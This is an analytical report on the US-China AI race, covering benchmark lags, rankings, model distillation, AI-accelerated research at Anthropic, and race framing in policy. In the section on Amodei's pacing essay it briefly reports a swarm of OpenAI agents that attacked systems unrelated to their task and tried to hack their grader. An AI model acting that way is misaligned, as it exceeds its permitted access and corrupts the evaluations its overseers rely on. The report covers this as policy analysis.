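The gap is widest in some specialised skills. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), published a joint assessment of how well Kimi K3, made by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. One test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 per cent, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world for general intelligence that month,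 but by mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (The Korea Times, 2026, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*).

### What a gap in months means

Converting scores into months requires another choice, because companies release models weeks or months apart and a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose American models scored 150 points on 1 January and 160 on 1 July, and a Chinese model scores 155 on 1 October. Comparing it with the last American model it has passed gives a gap of nine months, comparing it with the next one above gives three, and drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives six. The blogger scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the straight line, which does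 not systematically overstate or understate the gap.

These methods count only what companies have released. Laboratories usually have stronger models that they are still testing, and a company that waits longer to release its models looks further behind than it is. Public rankings therefore cannot rule out a larger American lead, or a Chinese model that nobody outside its laboratory has seen, and this uncertainty is the one respect in which AI still resembles the missile gap.

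### Two rankings of national technology

A country may be behind in AI models and ahead in the technologies around them. Harvard's Belfer Center and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute have each ranked countries across several technologies and reached opposite results.

The Belfer Center's index, published in June 2025, covers 25 countries and five sectors. It gives semiconductors 35 per cent of the total score, AI 25 per cent, biotechnology 20 per cent, space 15 per cent and quantum technology 5 per cent. The United States scored 84.3 and China 65.6. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the United States would come first under any weights because it led in all five sectors. Its lead was narrowest in biotechnology.

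The December 2025 edition of ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker ranked China first in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States first in the other eight. In the tracker's figures for 2003 to 2007, which covered 64 technologies, the United States led in 60 and China in three.

ASPI and the Belfer Center differ mainly because they measure different things. ASPI calculates each country's share of the most-cited tenth of research papers from the past five years in each technology. The Belfer Center combines many indicators, including funding, skilled people and manufacturing capacity. The contrast is sharpest for chips. ASPI found in 2024 that China had taken the lead in research on the design and manufacture of advanced chips, but a Chinese laboratory can publish an influential paper about a chip that no Chinese factory can make.

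ASPI treats influential research as an early sign of future capability. China's drug industry is a good example, since its companies began to win large licensing deals after years of rising publications. But citations are an imperfect guide to influence, because scientists tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which helps a country with as many scientists as China. The count also gives every technology equal weight, so a lead in one of 74 narrow fields counts as much as a lead in AI.

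The Belfer index is the better guide to what a country can do now, and ASPI's tracker may be more useful for judging the next ten or twenty years. Neither measures how much a technology contributes to national power, which would require data on how widely firms and armed forces use it. Ding's work on diffusion suggests that this breadth of use matters most.

Some figures in the AI Index favour the United States and others favour China. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The comparison leaves out Chinese state funds, so it exaggerates the difference. China had 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2 per cent of AI publications.

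| What the measure counts | Source | Leader | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined, since 2023 | Epoch AI | United States | Seven months on average |
| A suite of benchmarks, April 2026 | CAISI | United States | About eight months |
| Users' votes, March 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | United States | 2.7 per cent |
| LiveBench, October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | United States | 3 per cent |
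| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | United States | 65 points to 47 |
| Cyberattack tests, July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | United States | 76.2 per cent to 32.2 |
| Private investment in AI | Stanford's AI Index | United States | 23 times China's |
| AI patent filings | Stanford's AI Index | China | 69.7 per cent of the world total |
| AI publications | Stanford's AI Index | China | 23.2 per cent of the world total |
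| Capacity in five sectors, 2025 | Belfer Center | United States | 84.3 points to 65.6 |
| Influential papers, 2025 | ASPI | China | First in 66 of 74 technologies |

People can choose patents and papers to show that China is winning, or the Artificial Analysis index to show that export controls work. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep describing China as catching up because they mix frontier models with less relevant things, even though evaluations have consistently put China's best models months behind. She thinks people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. The missile gap and the Fifth Generation project are earlier cases of both errors. She also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

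### How knowledge leaks

If the best Chinese models are four to 14 months behind, Chinese companies have so far matched each leading American model within about a year. They have done so with far less compute, which suggests that much of what American companies learn reaches them.

Publication is the oldest way for a leading laboratory's ideas to reach its rivals. In 2017 researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the type of program that nearly all large language models rely on, and OpenAI used it to build the models behind ChatGPT. Laboratories publish less now, but ideas still spread when their employees change jobs and talk to each other.

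A company may also give its model away by publishing the weights. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months before then. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These releases help American developers as well as Chinese ones, because many of the best open models are Chinese.

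A competitor can also copy a closed model by *distillation*, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This costs less than the original research because good answers contain much of what the first developer paid to learn. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, despite the American accusations in September. A company that relies only on distillation can stay close behind the leader but cannot overtake it.

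OpenAI's o1 is the best-known case of a short lead. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. It had trained o1 to work through a problem in many steps before answering, which greatly improved its results in mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many of the same tests. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and described its training, which rewarded the model for correctly solving problems whose answers a computer could check.

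OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but releasing the model revealed the most valuable piece of information, that the approach worked. Other laboratories could then stop testing alternatives and put their people and chips into this one. The advantage o1 gave OpenAI lasted about four months, and once R1 was published, anyone could read how to build a similar model. OpenAI still had some lead, since it had announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024.

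Companies and governments can slow leakage. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation and that DeepSeek is struggling because American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it can no longer rent enough advanced chips abroad. In September, Mozilla estimated that open models were three to six months behind, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months.

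### Whether a lead can compound

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that future leads will last longer, because the company with the best model will also have the best research assistant and so may widen its lead.

The best evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

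Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The calculation includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

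The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, so part of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with its rivals. Many of the tests have clear answers, and AI may be improving less on research questions that don't.

Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason supports the leakage view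 in one respect, because a roadmap would help rivals only if the speed-up came at least partly from methods they could copy, not just from having the strongest model.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. But in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster when they had actually taken 19 per cent longer. Today's tools are far better, but that misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

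Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research as a whole would speed up by less than that. Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code and half on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If the coding becomes 12 times as fast, the whole job takes 54 per cent of the time it used to, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would work only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's output of code, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The limit would be higher if AI also learned to choose better experiments, because fewer would be wasted.

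### OpenAI's pretraining data

That November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers first *pretrain* a model by teaching it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They usually measure success by *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, which falls as predictions improve. Pachocki reported the log-perplexity of each generation of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to solve major open problems in mathematics at about 0.76.

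Assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, which rises to about 47 per cent at 0.76. The change looks small for such a large difference in ability, and Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This looks like a lead that has begun to compound, though Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. He adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models, and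 he thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use chips that had been waiting for a larger model. Consistent with this, thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same log-perplexity, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came from what it did after pretraining. If gw is right, the sudden fall in 2026 was a one-time release of accumulated gains, and other companies could achieve the same.

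The loss measure is also open to question. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample and may not have corrected for a change in how they divide text into tokens. The improvement was also weaker on other measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December for why the loss data had broken with the earlier trend while two capability indexes had not. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long answers, which a test of predicting one token at a time would not measure.

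Epoch AI estimates that in the previous acceleration, which began in April 2024, the best scores on its index started to rise almost twice as fast. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, at roughly the same time. The speed-up came from this new method, which DeepSeek had copied by January 2025. An industry can therefore nearly double its pace without the leaders pulling away from the followers.

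### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

The two views could both be right, because they are partly about different quantities. If every developer's speed depends only on how good its own best model is, a follower seven months behind will go through the same stages as the leader, including the same acceleration, seven months later. Compounding therefore does not lengthen the follower's lag in months.

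It does enlarge the difference in ability. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year:

| Pace of the frontier | What a seven-month lag amounts to |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 8 points |
| 28 points a year | 16 points |
| 56 points a year | 33 points |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 25 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was released 18 months earlier, in May 2024. If progress ran at four times the old pace, a Chinese laboratory could stay its usual seven months behind and have models much less capable than the American ones. That gap would matter most where the two sides' systems act directly against each other, as in cyberattacks.

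The lag itself grows only if the leader has something that the follower will lack when it reaches the same stage. This could be more chips, since American companies own far more of them. It could also be revenue, because the company with the best model can charge for it and spend the money on the next one. RAND's simulations of a decisive economic advantage depend on this kind of feedback. Leakage shortens the lag. A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers prevents rivals from distilling it, so a speed-up through AI research may also reduce leakage.

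### What would tell the two apart

A longer Chinese lag in 2027 would not prove that leads compound, because the November rule on rented chips and the new defences against distillation should also lengthen it. Other American companies are a better comparison, since they can buy the best chips and hire from the leaders. If Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI still fall steadily further behind Anthropic and OpenAI, compounding is the most likely reason. If they stay close while Chinese companies fall further behind, the controls are probably the cause.

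So far the American companies are close together. By September, new models from Meta, SpaceXAI and the two leaders had pushed Kimi K3 down the rankings. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier in the year. The two figures are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens the same way. But Microsoft has long had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so its result is weaker evidence that American companies in general are close together.

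A second test would be how long others take to reproduce a new method. DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, when it could still query American models freely and rent good chips abroad. If Chinese laboratories need a year or more to reproduce the next comparable advance, and American laboratories need only a few months, restrictions on access matter more than compounding. If nobody else can reproduce it, the discoverer's own AI may have become the decisive resource.

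METR could also repeat its assessment, at Anthropic and elsewhere, because a single doubling of speed fits both accounts. If the gains compound, the speed-up should grow with each new model, whereas a stock of old research or a newly copied method would produce a burst that then levels off. Companies that release models more often can appear to be improving faster, so one of Epoch AI's methods of testing for acceleration draws a line between successive record scores.

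Comparing countries would require Chinese laboratories to report results on the same test. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested measuring *bits per byte*, the amount of information a model still needs to reproduce each byte of text exactly. This measure doesn't depend on how a company divides text into tokens. Companies would still need a common set of test data that none of them had used in training, and so far Microsoft is the only other company to have reported a result on OpenAI's.

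## What the race framing does to policy

Nobody knows exactly how long the American lead is, but companies and officials have used the race to argue for action since at least 2017. That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

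### Who used the argument, and for what

*Race framing* means describing a technological rivalry as a contest of speed with a winner and a loser. The fullest record of its use in Washington comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, whose research is the basis of the Transformer article. They posted their paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, online on 28 April 2026, and Rendall and colleagues still listed it as unpublished that October. These are some of the cases in Transformer:

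| Who cited the race with China | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | 2018 | No new limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | 2021 | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | 2024 | Defeat of a California safety bill |
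| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 2024 onwards | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Looser controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data |
| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | 2025 | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |

Amodei and Nvidia both want the United States to win the race, but Amodei argued for denying China advanced chips and Nvidia for keeping China dependent on American ones. The race framing mainly makes both proposals sound urgent, without showing which is better. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

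Many people who use the argument also believe it. Two Axios reporters, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, recalled that senior Biden officials, who were not selling anything, talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private were "unusually blunt" that they weighed every risk by whether it would let China get ahead. Transformer has interests of its own. Liu disclosed in the article that its main funder also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls.

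The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, found in 2019 that the loudest voices on the AI race came from the industry and the American defence establishment, as its *US-China AI Race* recalls. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a move from deregulation to industrial policy, in which the government buys AI, clears the way for data centres and restricts rivals' access to chips. Companies now cite the race when they ask for government support as well as when they oppose regulation.

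Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Most witnesses represented the technology industry, and she found that participants dismissed stricter approaches as anything from infeasible to anti-American. She identified themes in what people said, so her analysis cannot show whether any senator changed a vote.

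### State laws

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training an AI model to test it for catastrophic risks and remain able to shut it down. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but he gave a different reason, that it judged models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The China argument was part of a successful campaign, though nobody can show that it decided the outcome.

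On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race, as Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many Republicans sided with their own states, which had laws protecting children and musicians from AI fakes. In December 2025 Trump, also citing the race, signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so it did much less than the ban would have.

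The race argument therefore seems to work best on decisions that few people follow, such as a budget request or the wording of a plan. It did badly in an open vote, where senators had to weigh it against harms their constituents already knew about.

### Budgets and the risks of imperfect alignment

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Over the same period, Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, argued that "we have to dominate", and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies data and tools for training models, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

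The sums were small for a technology that officials said would decide the rivalry. The Pentagon's 2024 request for AI was about 0.2 per cent of the $842 billion it wanted that year. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles, so it is not comparable with the 2024 figure. The war in Ukraine also gave the Pentagon a reason to buy drones, regardless of any race to build the best model.

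Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 affected safety more directly. Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and which is larger depends on the system and the timing. Suppose software that recommends targets is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and six more months of work would halve that. If an army at war would use it 10,000 times in those months, waiting avoids 200 errors but gives up 9,800 correct recommendations, and a commander might well prefer to have it now. An army at peace loses only practice by waiting. Counting every error as equally bad, as this example does, would also be a serious mistake for software that warns of a nuclear attack. Hegseth's sentence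 is reasonable for a cheap drone in a war, but he applied it to the whole department.

### Whether fewer rules bring a lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Most critics attack the race metaphor, but Abiri accepts the rivalry and asks whether deregulation makes a country safer. He argues that it does only if rules slow companies considerably, the speed gained by removing them brings a lasting lead, and that lead adds more security than the missing rules take away.

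He rejects the first assumption because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since percentage gaps between test scores mean little and American companies widened their lead again on some tests in 2026. The time by which Chinese models lag American ones, four to 14 months, supports his point better.

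On the second assumption, he cites companies that say clear rules help them, and research on environmental law, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. AI may differ because a model could be out of date in a year, so a six-week test takes up more of its useful life than it would for a power station that runs for decades. But nobody who claims that safety rules would end the United States' lead has measured the effect either. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and American companies have led throughout.

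The third assumption matters most. Here Abiri considers cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, help with biological weapons after that, and eventually systems that people cannot control. In each case, he argues, removing safeguards at home gives adversaries the same dangerous tools. His argument is strongest for models that an American company makes widely available or fails to protect from theft, and weaker for models built in China, which American rules do not reach. If capabilities spread within months, as he argues, American rules can delay some of these dangers, but only an agreement with other countries can prevent them. Abiri's title refers to that problem. If each government drops its rules to keep up with the others, all of them end up less safe and none gains a lead.

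### What the public thinks

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults to test whether messages about an AI arms race change minds. They reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The second also read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, the third read about the dangers of an arms race, and the fourth read an appeal to common humanity. Respondents then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and how much they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

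On average, people agreed weakly with both statements. The nationalist message made no clear difference. Only the warning about the dangers did, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. That is a small change, less than a third of a point on the five-point scale, because average agreement was already weak. The experiment could not measure the effect of race framing itself, since even the comparison group had read that a race was beginning.

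Michael Horowitz had found a larger effect for weapons. In survey experiments published in 2016, Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Fear of a rival may therefore raise support for a particular weapon more than support for spending in general. In the 2026 laboratory game on AI races, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, so telling people they are losing may affect their choices more than telling them there is a race.

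Recent polls show little public support for developing AI faster at the expense of safety. In a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded to help the United States compete, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent preferred the fastest development with fewer rules. Roughly four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower development, found that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built.

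Schmidt's think tank had no incentive to find so much support for caution, so the first poll is more convincing than the second. But neither question mentioned that caution might let China take the lead. Many Americans evidently want both safety and the lead, and pollsters rarely ask them how much of one they would give up for the other.

### The case for the frame

Defenders of race framing begin with the rivalry, which is not in doubt. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy co-founded by Trump's former National Security Adviser Robert O'Brien, argues that AI is becoming part of the industrial base that supports economic and military power. The firm lists overregulation and fiscal dysfunction among America's main obstacles, and thinks China has done more to overcome its own obstacles. It sells advice to companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but its claim about the industrial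 base is close to Sullivan's and Ding's views.

Fear of a rival has also led the United States to fund useful work. After Sputnik, Congress spent heavily on science teaching and student loans through the National Defense Education Act of 1958. In 2022 members of both parties presented the CHIPS and Science Act, with about $52 billion for the chip industry, as an answer to China. Some AI safety work gets money in the same way, so researchers who want that money have a good reason to mention China. The Action Plan, which opens with a race for dominance, also calls for research into how AI models work and how to control them, because the Pentagon cannot rely on systems it does not understand.

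If American companies pause and Chinese ones do not, the United States may lose its lead with little gain in safety. The strength of this objection depends on the length of the pause. If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, a six-week delay uses up a fifth of the lead, and a year's delay is longer than the lead itself. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one country, but officials often use it against much smaller measures, such as an audit that adds days or weeks to a release.

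### Proposals to slow down in 2026

In 2026, several people who had warned about China tried to slow AI down without abandoning the contest. The government had already been more cautious than its rhetoric. Trump issued an executive order on AI security in June, and the Commerce Department's export order that month led Anthropic to switch off two models. Security fits the race frame more easily than alignment does, since a rival could use a stolen model or exploit a flaw in a model's safeguards.

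In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

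Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent they could verify compliance. Amodei argued that a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that extra time would now be valuable.

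Amodei also wanted to preserve the American lead. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and rented compute, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Two months later, in November, Washington issued a rule restricting rented compute.

Amodei's competitors were more receptive to his proposal than either government. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect users without slowing the race inside the laboratories.

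Trump called demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Beijing objected to the other half of the essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to KPBS. Amodei needs Beijing's cooperation for his third step, but the controls he asked for give Beijing a reason to refuse. He would probably answer that only a country with a secure lead can risk slowing down. Chinese officials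 have little reason to accept that, because they would be helping to keep their own country behind.

In the United States, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race could lead to the worst outcomes but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserves each company's position benefits the leader, although evaluators with real access could also embarrass it.

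On 29 September the White House published the Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That day Trump also predicted "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

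Trump rejected every proposed guardrail that would slow AI developers down. He accepted a hotline, voluntary audits and a promise of human control over major military decisions, none of which slows any developer down. This pattern helps reconcile two statements that seem to contradict each other, his dismissal of the danger as a hoax in September and his announcement of joint guardrails with Xi in November.

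### The second essay and OpenAI's limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

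That estimate shows how little one company can do alone, a point that both Amodei and the defenders make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's case against stopping depends partly on that belief, because if careful work cannot make AI safe, keeping ahead of China only determines which country has the accident.

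On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI had just published for its own models.

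Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which improves models in other ways. The proposal has the same difficulty as Amodei's second step, since American companies could sign it but no Chinese laboratory has published comparable figures.

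Some industry leaders no longer treat the race as a reason to reject all restraint, though they did much to spread that idea, and officials now repeat it to them. So far their proposals have changed how companies work with evaluators, but no government has adopted a limit on the speed of AI development.

### Whether the frame creates the race

In a *security dilemma*, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and rivals cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in its rival's, and outsiders cannot tell which use a data centre serves. Researchers disagree about whether AI makes attack easier than defence.

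Race framing can make the dilemma worse by changing what each government expects of the other, even if neither changes its aims. Suppose a government values the outcomes as follows: 4 if both countries hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 3.2 on average and racing 2.8. If a speech about dominance lowers that chance to 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. The government therefore races, and its rival takes this as proof that the speech was right.

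This result depends on the government preferring mutual restraint to winning alone. If racing alone were worth 5, more than mutual restraint, the government would race whatever it expected its rival to do. People who believe the winner takes everything therefore have no reason to worry about provoking China, because they assume it will race anyway.

Some evidence supports the warning by Rendall and colleagues that American talk of a race could push China into one. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared in July 2025. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The clearest example is American chip controls, which made self-reliance urgent for Beijing. Chinese buyers took few H200s when Washington relaxed the controls, so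 this kind of response can outlast the policy that caused it.

American race rhetoric explains only part of Chinese policy. China adopted its national AI plan in 2017, before the American controls, and it would want better weapons and factories whatever American officials said. It has also shown few signs of racing to build superintelligence. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the literature on the comparison with the Cold War. The critics it cites argue that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and drives self-reinforcing militarisation. The last claim fits the evidence on chips and military AI better than the evidence on superintelligence. American rhetoric has probably made compromise harder for people on both sides who want it, though it did not create the rivalry.

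### Countries that are neither American nor Chinese

Most governments cannot hope to win a race for the best model, and the race framing gives them few roles except ally, customer or battleground. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) concludes that Britain cannot outcompete China in technologies like AI and should not reduce the relationship to a "technology arms race", and suggests looking for common cause with China on AI safety. The British government was moving closer to Washington at the time. In February 2025 it joined the United States in declining to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

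European officials describe the contest differently. According to a comparison of official narratives published by the British International Studies Association, the European Union accepts being one AI leader among several and treats trustworthy AI as its trademark. The EU regards the United States as both competitor and partner, and China as a systemic rival with which it can sometimes cooperate. Yet the fear of falling behind also affects its laws. In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm done by AI, and that November it proposed to delay its rules for high-risk systems. European firms had lobbied for both changes, using arguments about competitiveness much like those of American firms.

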